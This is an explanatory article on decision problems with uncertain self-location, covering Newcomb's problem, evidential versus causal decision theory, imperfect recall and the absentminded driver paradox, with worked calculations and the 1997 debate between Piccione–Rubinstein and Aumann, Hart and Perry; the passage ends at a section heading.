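# Newcomb-type problems with uncertain position: Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb problem and the absentminded driver

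## Newcomb's problem, decision trees and forgetting

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. Usually the agent is uncertain about the world, such as whether it will rain or which card lies face down. In a smaller family of problems, the agent knows exactly how the situation works but not its own position in it. It may have faced the same choice an hour ago and forgotten. It may not know whether someone who predicts its choice has already acted on the prediction. It may even be a copy that the predictor runs to find out what the original will do. Philosophers use the term "self-locating belief" for a belief about where or when one is.

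This family of problems draws on two puzzles. The physicist William Newcomb devised the first, Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The second comes from economics. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an absentminded driver who cannot tell two highway exits apart and who, on reaching one, finds a reason to drop the plan he made before setting out. In 2001 the philosopher Nick Bostrom added uncertainty about position to Newcomb's problem. The central question in all of this work is whether an agent reasoning from inside such a problem can arrive at the plan it would have picked before the problem began.

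### Newcomb's problem

A chooser sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already studied her and forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that she would take that box alone. She knows all this, and also that the predictor is usually right.

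| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the conditions for Newcomb's problem: the predictor fills the box before the chooser starts her final deliberation, nothing changes the contents afterwards, causes do not run backwards in time, and the predictor is right equally often about people who take one box and people who take two. Neal adds that the chooser must know nothing about herself that gives her reason to think the predictor more or less reliable in her own case, a condition most writers leave unstated. He illustrates it with a published story in which a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked her only whether she studies philosophy, and also knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly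 take both boxes. She can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so her situation is not Newcomb's problem.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by its expected outcome, given that one performs it. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, a chooser who takes one box has a 0.9 probability of finding the million, so her expected payoff is $900,000. If she takes both, her expected payoff is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, which is $101,000. Under EDT, she should therefore take one box, and Neal calculates that this holds as long as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

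Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would cause, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The choice cannot influence whether the million is in the box. If the chooser's probability that it is there, before choosing, is q, then taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so CDT recommends taking both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

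*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) contrasts EDT and CDT using A for the act and U for the payoff. EDT picks the act a with the largest E(U | A = a), the average payoff among agents who do a. CDT picks the act with the largest E(U(a)), the average payoff if an outside intervention set the act to a. The two numbers differ whenever an act is correlated with a good outcome without causing it. Sjölander's running example is a gene that inclines people to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. In the usual version, smoking itself does no harm, but smokers still fall ill more often than non-smokers. People who find it silly to give up a harmless pleasure just to avoid bad news about their genes share the intuition behind CDT.

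Intuitions about Newcomb's problem are more divided. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, recall that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box, and they quote Nozick's observation that people divide almost evenly, with many on each side thinking the other side silly. Wolpert and Benford believe that the two camps are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the chooser sets how likely she is to take one box, and the predictor sets how the forecast varies with the choice. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor sets the forecast, and the chooser makes a choice that cannot vary with it. They prove that nobody can play both games at once and conclude that this dissolves the paradox. Neal objects that their description of the two-boxer's game removes the predictor's skill, without which there is no Newcomb's problem. He seems right, because two-boxers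 never denied that the forecast correlates with the choice, only that the choice causes it. Neal notes that there is still no consensus after fifty-seven years.

### Judging an act and judging a plan

If the chooser instead settles what she will do before the predictor has looked at her, the case for one box is easy, because she will probably find the million only if she has committed to taking one box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call a plan ex ante optimal if it has the highest expected payoff as judged before the problem begins. In Newcomb's problem that plan is to take one box, but a chooser who follows CDT at the moment of choice takes both.

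Defenders of CDT can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes one way to do so, which is to hold that cultivating a disposition to take one box is rational, because the disposition earns the million, even though taking one box is irrational. On this view, a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 chose rationally but had failed to cultivate the disposition that would have earned more.

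The meaning of "beforehand" matters if, for example, the predictor reads the chooser's DNA at birth. Cooper and colleagues point out that from any standpoint after her birth, a causal planner still prefers two boxes, because no commitment she makes by then can affect the prediction. They therefore mean ex ante optimality in an evidential sense, where adopting a plan counts as evidence about whatever is correlated with it. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) uses a prediction made before birth to show that even a causal agent who can bind herself irrevocably may end up with only $1,000.

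EDT can also recommend an act that differs from the plan it would have recommended beforehand. If both boxes are transparent, a chooser can see whether the million is there, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and evidential and causal agents alike take both boxes. A good predictor foresees this, so both kinds of agent usually get only $1,000. Meacham observes that an evidential agent who could bind herself before looking would bind herself to taking one box, and would usually get the million. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne hold that losses that fall only on agents who cannot bind themselves do not count against a decision theory. Meacham argues against this defense. The dispute matters for problems about uncertain position because the agents in them have usually passed the planning stage, and the question is what they can still work out for themselves.

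### Decision trees and what an agent can tell apart

Newcomb's problem has a single choice. Game theorists draw problems with several choices in a row as a tree. In Piccione and Rubinstein's version, each point of the tree is a history, the sequence of actions that led there. The tree starts from the empty history. Some actions are the agent's, and others are chance moves, such as a coin toss, to which the agent assigns fixed probabilities. A history after which nobody moves is terminal and has a payoff.

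The agent's decision points fall into information sets, which are groups of points that the agent cannot tell apart when it acts. The agent knows which set it has reached and can form beliefs about which point in the set it is at. Every point in a set must offer the same actions, because otherwise the agent could tell the points apart by the actions available.

A Newcomb predictor is hard to represent in such a tree. If we draw the filling of the opaque box as a chance move and put the two resulting points, full and empty, in one information set, the probability of the million is the same whatever the chooser's strategy is, so taking both boxes is the better choice. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by adding to the problem a function that specifies how other parts of the world depend on the agent's strategy.

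An agent may be unable to tell decision points apart merely because it never learned the difference. A goalkeeper who has to dive before seeing where the ball goes has imperfect information but has forgotten nothing. Perfect recall concerns only memory. Each decision point has a list of the information sets the agent passed through to reach it and the action it took at each. The agent has perfect recall if all points in the same information set have the same list. Otherwise it has imperfect recall, meaning that it loses information it once held about events or its own earlier choices.

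There are three simple ways to lose it.

In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a player forgets the outcome of a chance event. She sees how a coin lands, then either stops and collects a sum or goes on. If she goes on, she must later name the side that came up, which she has forgotten by then.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde et al., 2024) describes a football player who picks a side for her penalty kick before the whistle and picks again just before striking the ball. She can score only if the two picks match, but when she makes the second, she has forgotten the first.

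*Not knowing whether one has already moved.* A patient needs to take exactly one pill in an evening. An alarm rings twice, and each time she decides whether to take one. She cannot tell whether a ring is the first or the second, or whether she has already taken a pill. This is absentmindedness, the form of imperfect recall in which one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. The kicker also forgets, but she always knows which of her two picks she is making.

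Piccione and Rubinstein rule out outside aids, so the patient may not keep a pillbox. They also stress that nobody in these stories needs a poor memory in the ordinary sense. A driver may remember perfectly what every junction looks like and still be unable to work out that he is at the seventeenth. In 1957 the mathematician John Isbell had in mind an organisation whose many agents share the same interests and follow the same simple instructions without hearing from one another. Tewolde and colleagues add the example of a driving assistant that must judge its driver's skill but may not store data about him.

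### Three kinds of strategy

A pure strategy assigns one action to each information set, and the agent takes that action every time it arrives there. With a mixed strategy, the agent chooses a pure strategy at random once, before anything happens. A behavioural strategy assigns a probability to each action at each information set, and the agent draws again at every visit.

The patient's case shows why the distinction matters. Suppose her payoff is 1 if she takes exactly one pill and 0 otherwise. Her pure strategies are to take a pill at every ring or at none, so she takes either two pills or none and gets 0. A mixed strategy only randomizes between these two, so it also gives her 0. But if she takes a pill with probability t at each ring, independently, she takes exactly one with probability 2t(1 − t), which reaches its maximum of ½ at t = ½.

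Isbell proved that without absentmindedness, some pure strategy always does at least as well as any behavioural one, and Piccione and Rubinstein repeat the proof. The result holds because the probabilities at any single information set then enter the expected payoff only once, as weights in an average, and shifting all the weight to the best action never lowers an average. With absentmindedness, probabilities from the same information set can be multiplied together along a single course of events, as t and 1 − t are above, so the best probability can lie strictly between 0 and 1.

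The penalty taker does better with a mixed strategy. She can toss one coin before the match to decide whether to go left twice or right twice, so the goalkeeper can't predict her picks but they always agree. If she tosses a separate coin at each pick, they disagree half the time. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies aside because using the result of the pre-match toss at the second pick amounts to remembering something.

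### When the best plan stays best

Piccione and Rubinstein's account of why forgetting matters to decision theory starts from a well-known result about perfect recall. A strategy is time consistent if, at every information set the agent actually reaches, no other way of continuing has a higher expected payoff, given what the agent should believe there. Under perfect recall, a strategy is ex ante optimal exactly when it is time consistent. An agent who forgets nothing can therefore choose an optimal plan at the start, reconsider it at every step, and never find a reason to change it.

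Two features of perfect recall make this work. First, all points in an information set share the same record of the agent's own actions, so when the agent works out how likely each point is, the probabilities of those actions cancel and only those of the chance moves remain. The agent's beliefs therefore do not depend on its own strategy. Second, the agent never forgets having passed through an information set, so the planner could have written separate instructions for everything that follows it. Any improvement the agent discovers on the way would therefore already have improved the plan, by the size of the improvement multiplied by the probability of getting that far.

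A player who expects to forget something can have a reason to abandon her best plan partway through. Suppose she sees a coin land and can either stop or go on to name the face, which she will have forgotten by then. After heads, stopping pays 2 and naming the face correctly pays 3. After tails, stopping pays 1 and naming it correctly pays 4. A wrong name pays nothing. The best plan is to stop on heads, go on after tails, and say "tails", for an average of 3. But if she sees heads, she would rather go on and say "heads", for 3 instead of 2. This works only if she still follows the new plan after forgetting the coin that prompted it. If she falls back on the original plan, she says "tails" and gets nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that a full description of such a problem has to state when the agent decides and how far its present knowledge can affect what it does after forgetting.

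An absentminded agent is also uncertain about its own place in the sequence. Suppose the patient hears the alarm and thinks it equally likely to be the first ring or the second. If t is her probability of taking a pill when the alarm rings, the probability that she has already taken one is t/2. A patient disposed always to take the pill should therefore think there is a 50% chance that she already has. She also has a reason to skip this one, because she either took a pill at the first ring or will take one at the second. A patient disposed never to take it can be sure that she has taken none, which gives her a reason to take one now.

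Piccione and Rubinstein trace the difficulty to an assumption in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice, that states of the world do not depend on the agent's act. "I am at the second exit" is not such a state, because whether the driver gets there depends on what he does at the first. Newcomb's problem also challenges this assumption, because the chooser's disposition is excellent evidence about whether the million is in the box, though it does not cause it to be there. If the predictor makes its forecast by running a copy of the chooser, she also cannot be sure which of the two she is. Both kinds of problem then raise the question of what an agent should do when its beliefs about its own position depend on what it is disposed to choose.

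## The absentminded driver: Piccione and Rubinstein, 1994–1997

The absentminded driver is about the simplest problem in which an agent's beliefs about its own position depend on what it plans to do. Piccione and Rubinstein circulated it in a Tel Aviv University working paper in 1994 and published it in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 1997. The problem needs a game tree in which one course of events can pass through the same information set twice. Harold Kuhn, who developed the modern form of game trees in the early 1950s, ruled such trees out. Isbell allowed them in 1957, as Hillas and Kvasov recount in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall*, but only a handful of papers used them before Piccione and Rubinstein did.

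### The drive home

A man sits in a bar late at night and plans his drive home. He has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit (payoff 4). The first exit leads into a disastrous area (payoff 0). If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway (payoff 1). The two intersections look the same to him, and when he comes to one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this while he is still in the bar.

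Suppose first that he cannot randomise. Both intersections belong to one information set, so his plan has to give the same instruction for both. If he plans to exit, he turns off at the first intersection and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he drives to the motel and gets 1. Continuing is the better plan, though neither takes him home.

He sets out and comes to an intersection. His plan to always continue takes him through both intersections, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at the first or the second, and α = 1/2. If he exits now, he gets either 0 or 4, for an expected payoff of 2. If he keeps to the plan, he gets 1. He would therefore rather exit, even though his preferences haven't changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

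If he acted on this thought, he would get 0, because he would have had the same thought at the first intersection and turned off there. A driver who exits at intersections never sees the second one, so he must be at the first, where exiting is worth 0 and driving on to the motel is worth 1. He should continue after all. But if he is a driver who continues, he is again equally likely to be at either intersection, and exiting again seems to be worth 2.

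The driver's reasoning never settles. If q is his probability of being at the second intersection, exiting is worth 4q and continuing is worth 1, so he should exit whenever q is above 1/4. A driver disposed to continue has q = 1/2 and so should exit, while a driver disposed to exit has q = 0 and so should continue.

### Randomising at the wheel

A driver who can toss a coin at each intersection does better. Let p be his probability of continuing, with a fresh draw each time. He turns off at the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and ends up at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

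4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

With a fair coin, the expected payoff is 5/4, which is more than the best pure plan yields. The maximum is 4/3, at p = 2/3. Under that plan he ends up in the disastrous area 3/9 of the time, at home 2/9 of the time, and at the motel 4/9 of the time.

The term is squared because the driver can follow the same instruction twice in one trip. Isbell's 1957 result implies that only an absentminded agent can gain from randomising in this way.

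Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a converse: for any tree with absentmindedness, some payoffs make randomising strictly better. This happens, for example, when the payoff is 1 for a single complete path that passes through one information set twice, with a different action each time, and 0 for every other path. A pure strategy repeats its action, so it never completes that path, whereas a strategy that gives every action positive probability sometimes does. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives a simplified driver example in which only the second exit has a payoff of 1 and every other outcome has a payoff of 0. Every pure strategy yields 0, while exiting with probability 1/2 at each intersection yields an expected payoff of 1/4.

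The driver's conflict can arise even when the best plan is pure. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a player chooses left or right twice without being able to tell the two occasions apart, and then once more at a separate information set. Three lefts pay 1, left followed by two rights pays 3, and anything else pays nothing. The best plan, even allowing for random ones, is always to go left. Yet when she faces one of the first two choices, she thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so going right from then on seems to be worth 1.5. If she acted on this reasoning every time, she would go right at the first choice and get nothing.

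### Two rules for guessing the intersection

The driver's reasoning at an intersection depends on α, the probability he assigns to being at the first one. Even odds seem obvious in the pure version, but it is less clear what α should be for a driver who continues with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein define two rules for α, and call beliefs that follow the first "consistent" and beliefs that follow the second "Z-consistent". Later writers call the rules thirding and halfing.

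Thirding counts visits. Imagine that the driver makes the trip on 900 nights with p = 2/3. He comes to the first intersection 900 times and to the second 600 times, so 900 of his 1,500 visits are to the first, and α = 3/5. In general, if P(h) is the probability that the strategy leads through decision point h, the rule is

belief in h = P(h) ÷ (the sum of P(h′) over all points h′ in the information set).

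The driver reaches the first intersection with probability 1 and the second with probability p, so α = 1/(1 + p). The formula resembles Bayes' rule, but its denominator is the expected number of visits, which is greater than 1 here and so can't be a probability. Piccione and Rubinstein show that ordinary updating gives the same answer if the agent is also uncertain about the time. Suppose the driver reaches the first intersection at one o'clock and, if he continues, the second at two. If he considers both hours equally likely and then learns that he is at an intersection, his probability for one o'clock is again 1/(1 + p).

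Halfing counts trips. Each complete course of events keeps the probability it had in the bar, and the visits within it share that probability equally. If P(z) is the probability of a course of events z, and n(z) is the number of times z passes through the information set, the rule is

belief in h = (the sum of P(z)/n(z) over every z that passes through h) ÷ (the sum of P(z) over every z that visits the information set).

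Every trip reaches the driver's information set, so the denominator is 1. He exits at the first intersection with probability 1 − p, and all of that weight goes to the first intersection. He reaches both intersections with probability p, and half of that weight goes to the first. His α is therefore (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2. For p = 1/2, thirding gives α = 2/3 and halfing gives α = 3/4.

The two rules agree about a driver who always continues, because then there is only one possible trip. They can disagree about a pure strategy if the game includes a chance move. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a chance move with even odds sends the player down either a short branch with one decision point or a long branch where her plan takes her through two. She can't tell the three points apart. Thirding gives each point probability 1/3, while halfing gives 1/2 to the point on the short branch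 and 1/4 to each of the others. Piccione and Rubinstein adopt thirding but say they have no firm view about which rule is right. They do note that halfing exposes this player to bets that lose money on average.

### Plans that survive a second look

A plan is time-consistent if the agent finds no reason to change it when he reviews it along the way. Piccione and Rubinstein test the driver's plan by giving him the beliefs that thirding derives from the plan he arrived with. He treats his past behaviour as fixed by that plan, but may choose a new p for the intersection he is at and the next one, if there is one. The test assumes that he could bind himself to the new p, which Piccione and Rubinstein admit is naive if he knows that he will be free to revise his plan again.

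If he is at the first intersection, a new p is worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. Altogether he expects

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

The slope of this expression in p is 7α − 3 − 6αp, which is zero at p = (7α − 3)/(6α). (If α is below 3/7, the best choice is p = 0.) With α = 1 the formula gives 2/3, the plan the driver made in the bar. Any smaller α gives a lower value, because exiting is the right choice at the second intersection, and any chance of being there is a reason to exit more often. So the best plan is time consistent only if the driver is sure that he is at the first intersection. But a driver who has been following that plan passes the first intersection two times out of three, and Piccione and Rubinstein call such certainty unreasonable.

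On the thirding rule his α is 3/5, and the formula then recommends p = 1/3, which swaps his chances of exiting and continuing. The new plan seems to be worth 1.8 to him and the old one 1.6. (Why the old plan should look better at the intersection than the 4/3 it was worth in the bar is a separate puzzle.)

The change makes him worse off if he makes it every time he reaches an intersection. On 900 trips with p = 2/3, he exits first 300 times, gets home 200 times and reaches the motel 400 times. With p = 1/3, he exits first 600 times, gets home the same 200 times and reaches the motel 100 times. He spends 300 more nights in the disastrous area and 300 fewer at the motel, so his average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1. The figure of 1.8 was calculated on the assumption that he reached the second intersection by following the old plan at the first. If he revises his plan at the first intersection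 too, he gets past it half as often.

A time-consistent p has to be the best response to the beliefs it generates, so it has to satisfy both p = (7α − 3)/6α and α = 1/(1 + p). If we substitute the second equation into the first, we find that a driver who arrives with p wants to change it to 2/3 − p/2. Starting from 2/3, he moves to 1/3, then 1/2, then 5/12, and so on, halving his distance from 4/9 at each step. At p = 4/9, α is 9/13 and he no longer wants to change p.

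The only time-consistent strategy is therefore to exit with probability 5/9. Its expected payoff, as calculated in the bar, is 4 × 4/9 − 3 × 16/81 = 32/27, or about 1.19. This is less than the 4/3 from the best plan, and less even than the 5/4 from tossing a fair coin at each intersection.

The table shows which new p the driver would want, given the p he arrives with.

| p on arrival | α by thirding | new p | α by halfing | new p |
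|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 4/9 | 7/9 | 11/21 |

Halfing would also lead the driver to abandon the best plan, the one he made in the bar. In the same kind of review, he would settle on p = 1/2, which is worth 5/4. That is closer to 4/3 than thirding gets him, but Piccione and Rubinstein remark that the paradox remains under either rule.

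Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to the first critics, turn the problem into a story about a computer program. At each intersection the driver runs a program that calculates the rational probability of continuing. It then lets him either accept the answer or replace the program with one that will continue with some other probability p* from then on. It seems that a rational driver should always accept the answer of a program that calculates what is rational. But if the program returns 2/3, and he assumes that he accepted it at any earlier intersection, he expects to gain by switching to any p* between 0 and 2/3. The only answer he never has reason to replace is 4/9. (The printed reply gives 5/9 as the probability of continuing, but it is the probability of exiting.)

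### The same conflict without absentmindedness

In Example 2 of Piccione and Rubinstein's paper, a player sees a coin land and must later name the face from memory. She never passes through the same information set twice, but she too wants to abandon her best plan if the coin lands heads, because she would rather go on and say "heads" than stop.

Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, point out that no single strategy looks best to her both after heads and after tails. If she could do what looks best in each case, she would average 3.5 instead of 3, but she would be saying different things at two points that she supposedly cannot tell apart.

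Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, finds it hard to make sense of the claim that her plan is time inconsistent. When she has to name the face, she has no evidence that she departed from the plan, so she will assume that she followed it and say "tails". He argues that if she can change what she will later believe, the tree should include that option, which would make it a different problem. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that passing on an order can be easier than passing on the information behind it. An officer who can see the battlefield may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell them whether to fire.

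Battigalli has the stronger argument in this example, although the point about armies is fair. The order "say heads" contains the very fact the player is supposed to have forgotten, and Piccione and Rubinstein exclude memory aids from the start.

Even to follow the original plan, she has to remember what it was. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs to be the same for heads and tails: stopping yields 2, saying the right name yields 3 and saying the wrong one yields −6. Stopping after heads and later saying "tails" is now as good as stopping after tails and later saying "heads". A player who forgets which of these plans she chose cannot work it out from the rules, and Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent one might stop in both cases. Rubinstein makes a related complaint in a later book chapter, *Modeling Limited Memory*, that the standard model does not specify whether an agent remembers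 its strategy, or remembers having changed it.

Conversely, a strategy can pass every review and still not be the best. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, chance decides in which order a player meets two information sets, and she may stop at either. Suppose that stopping at the first one she meets pays 2, stopping at the second pays 0, and never stopping pays 1.5. The best plan is to stop wherever she is. But a player who is used to going on thinks, at either information set, that she has a 50% chance of having already passed the other one. Stopping then seems to be worth only 1, so she goes on. She does so only because she believes that she would have gone on before, and *Modeling Limited Memory* compares this to a bad equilibrium inside one person's mind.

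Piccione and Rubinstein prove that both kinds of divergence disappear if the problem meets two conditions on memory. First, it must not involve absentmindedness. Second, whenever two points in the same information set lie on histories that split at a chance move, the player must have passed through the same information sets on the way to both. In Battigalli's paraphrase, she always remembers what she knew about chance but may forget her own choices. Under these conditions, a strategy is ex ante optimal if and only if it is time consistent.

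A player who forgets only her own choices can recover them from her plan, provided the plan is pure and she is following it. Any better continuation she finds midway could therefore have been part of the plan from the start. The coin player can't recover how the coin landed this way, because her plan doesn't determine it. The driver's problem has no chance moves, so it satisfies the second half of the condition and fails only because he is absentminded.

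The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002) replaces it with a weaker one called A-loss recall. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) defines A-loss recall as the absence of absentmindedness, plus the requirement that if two points in one information set have different records, those records first differ in one of the player's own actions. She may then forget even what she learned about chance, as long as the forgetting traces back to a choice of her own that she could reconstruct from her plan.

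### Two principles and a state that depends on the act

Economists already knew that people sometimes want to abandon their plans, usually because their tastes change or they learn something new. But the driver's tastes stay the same, and he learns nothing unexpected when he reaches an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore see a conflict between two principles of rationality. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not check it again when carrying it out, unless his information or preferences have changed. The second is that a person should at every moment maximise his expected payoff, given his beliefs at the time. In the pure version, the driver should continue according to the first principle and exit according to the second.

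Some of their critics thought the pure version uninteresting, since a driver who can toss a coin can do better. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the paradox has its full force in that version. They argue that rational choice is always choice from a given set of options, and they see no reason why that set must include a random device.

Piccione and Rubinstein also call commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", which settles what the driver should do if he can commit himself. It does not explain what is wrong with his reasoning at the intersection, and they take no firm position on that. They examine two possible solutions. One is to divide the driver into separate selves, each of whom controls a single intersection. The other is to give up the second principle for cases like his, where the probabilities of the points in an information set depend on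 what the agent does there.

The argument for giving it up rests on Savage's requirement that states of the world not depend on the act. Without a coin, the driver's choice looks like an ordinary decision that meets this requirement.

| | At the first intersection | At the second intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 |
| Continue to the end | 1 | 1 |

To compare the rows, Savage's theory requires a probability for each column that is the same whichever row the driver chooses. Here the probabilities depend on the row, because he can be at the second intersection only if he continued at the first, and he makes the same decision at both. The columns have probability 1/2 each if he continues, but the first column has probability 1 if he exits. The calculation that made exiting seem to be worth 2 applied the probabilities for continuing to the row for exiting.

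This explains why the driver's reasoning fails, but it is less clear about what should replace that reasoning. He cannot avoid having some opinion about where he is, so a theory that forbids him to use it has to say how he should decide instead. More recently, *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) returns to whether absentmindedness is compatible with classical decision theory, or whether game trees are less general than their users claim. It distinguishes the phenomenon from the model. The story of a driver who can't tell two exits apart is consistent, and the difficulty may lie in the tree that represents both of his visits as a single information set.

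## What the driver can control: the replies of 1997

*Games and Economic Behavior* published Piccione and Rubinstein's paper in 1997, together with replies from other game theorists and a closing answer to them. The dispute was about what the driver is choosing when he reconsiders at an intersection; hardly anyone disputed the arithmetic. He may be choosing a probability of continuing for this intersection and any later one, as in the review that moved him from p = 2/3 to p = 1/3. Or he may be choosing only what to do at this intersection, while his behaviour at the other one stays as planned. In that case, reconsidering gives him no reason to change the plan he made in the bar. In their closing answer, Piccione and Rubinstein sort the replies by this question and by whether the driver makes a plan before he sets out.

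### Changing one visit at a time

The narrower kind of review has a precedent in the economist Robert Strotz's 1956 work on people whose tastes change over time. Strotz treated such a person as a collection of selves, none of whom can control what the later ones do. This division makes no difference for an agent who forgets nothing and whose tastes stay the same, because if no change at a single information set would improve the plan, no larger change would either.

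The driver has only one information set, so assigning one self to each information set would make a single self decide for both intersections. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore assign a separate self to each intersection. A plan passes their "modified multiself" test if the self at the current intersection cannot gain by acting differently there while his "twin-self" at the other intersection keeps to the plan. The driver derives his beliefs about where he is from the plan by thirding.

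Under the best plan, p = 2/3, the driver's probability of being at the first intersection is α = 3/5. Exiting gets him 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so it is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first intersection, his twin takes over at the second, exits with probability 1/3, and earns 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 on average. If he continues from the second, he reaches the motel and gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, the same as exiting, so he loses nothing by choosing at random in the planned proportions. This is true only at p = 2/3, because he would strictly prefer to continue at any lower p and to exit at any higher one.

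The test gives this answer only with thirding. Under halfing, α is 2/3, so exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3. The driver would then abandon the best plan and continue for certain.

The driver's case is an instance of a general result, Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 3: every ex ante optimal behavioural strategy passes the modified multiself test. The proof compares a change at one visit with a small change to the whole plan. Suppose that at some information set the agent would gain, by her thirding beliefs, from doing B instead of A just this once. Now go back to the planning stage and move a small probability ε from A to B. On any course of events, the chance that this alters two visits is of the order of ε², which is negligible when ε is small. The plan therefore improves by roughly

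ε × (the sum, over all points h in the information set, of P(h) × the gain from switching once at h),

where P(h) is the probability that the plan leads through h. Thirding weights the same gains by the same probabilities and then divides by the expected number of visits, which is positive. So if the agent would gain from switching once, the plan would also gain from the small shift, and it was not the best plan to begin with.

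In the driver's problem, the expected payoff calculated in the bar is 4p − 3p², which has slope 4 − 6p. At an intersection, the expected gain from continuing just this once, rather than exiting, is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). This is the slope divided by the expected number of intersections visited, so both are zero at p = 2/3.

The proposition assumes that every decision point belongs to exactly one information set. This assumption can fail. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who would recognize the first intersection when he was there, but at the second could not tell which one he had reached. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops the assumption and constructs a case in which the best plan fails the test.

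The proof also needs an agent who can randomise, because it moves a small amount of probability from one action to another. Without a coin, the driver has no plan that passes the test. The plan to continue fails because exiting this once seems to be worth 2 instead of 1, as before. The plan to exit fails because if he continues this once at the first intersection, a twin will exit at the second and he will get 4 instead of 0. In a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai (2009) counts this against the test, since the driver without a coin still has a best plan, which is to continue. It also matters for the dispute of 1997, because Piccione and Rubinstein hold that the paradox has its full force in the version without a coin, where no plan passes the test.

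### Acting only where he is

Three game theorists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Aumann, Hart and Perry, gave the strongest defence of the narrow view. In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), they call the example "provocative and worth having" but find no paradox or inconsistency in it. They describe Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis as "questionable", having softened the word from "unsound" in a 1996 version of the paper.

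Aumann and colleagues observe that the driver can determine what he does at the intersection where he is, but not what he does at the other, "where he isn't". They also observe that he must accept the same reasoning at both intersections, and that he knows this. To respect both observations, they look for an equilibrium between the driver here and the driver there. The driver assumes that he continues with probability q at the other intersection and works out his best action at this one with q held fixed. A plan is acceptable only if q is also a best choice here. Aumann and colleagues call a plan that meets this condition "action-optimal" and the best plan made in the bar "planning-optimal". The condition is the modified multiself test, which later writers restate as causal decision theory combined with thirding. Piccione and Rubinstein had themselves worked it out with help from Aumann and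 another game theorist, Roger Myerson.

The review that moved the driver from 2/3 to 1/3 conflicts with both observations. He sets a new probability for an intersection he has not reached, and he assumes that if he has already passed one, he did not reason there as he is reasoning now. Aumann and colleagues conclude that once both mistakes are corrected, the driver should follow his original plan. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997), they add that this holds generally and that imperfect recall does not entail time inconsistency.

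Piccione and Rubinstein accept that these assumptions are plausible but deny that they are the only reasonable ones. To the charge that only a "mysterious psychic process" could let the driver control his action at the next intersection, they reply that the narrow view needs one too, because something has to make him believe that changing his mind now is a single event with no bearing on what he will do later, even though he will face exactly the same circumstances again. The driver's choice at one intersection is good evidence about his choice at the other, and the two sides disagree, as in Newcomb's problem, about whether he may count that evidence when he decides.

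Aumann and colleagues also complain that Piccione and Rubinstein never describe an explicit scenario in which the paradox occurs. Piccione and Rubinstein compare this to asking for an explicit example of a barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves. They say they have provided a scenario if it may include the way the driver reasons, and that no scenario could contain a paradox if his reasoning has to follow from assumptions that guarantee consistency.

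Aumann and colleagues have the better case about control if the driver can only steer at the intersection where he is, since turning there does not make him turn at the other. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) later side with them, arguing that in many games with imperfect recall it is hard to make sense of a player's controlling her future actions. But a driver might also be able to make a lasting resolution or set a device to steer for him. The game tree does not show whether he can, and Piccione and Rubinstein set out to expose this ambiguity.

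### A worse plan that also passes

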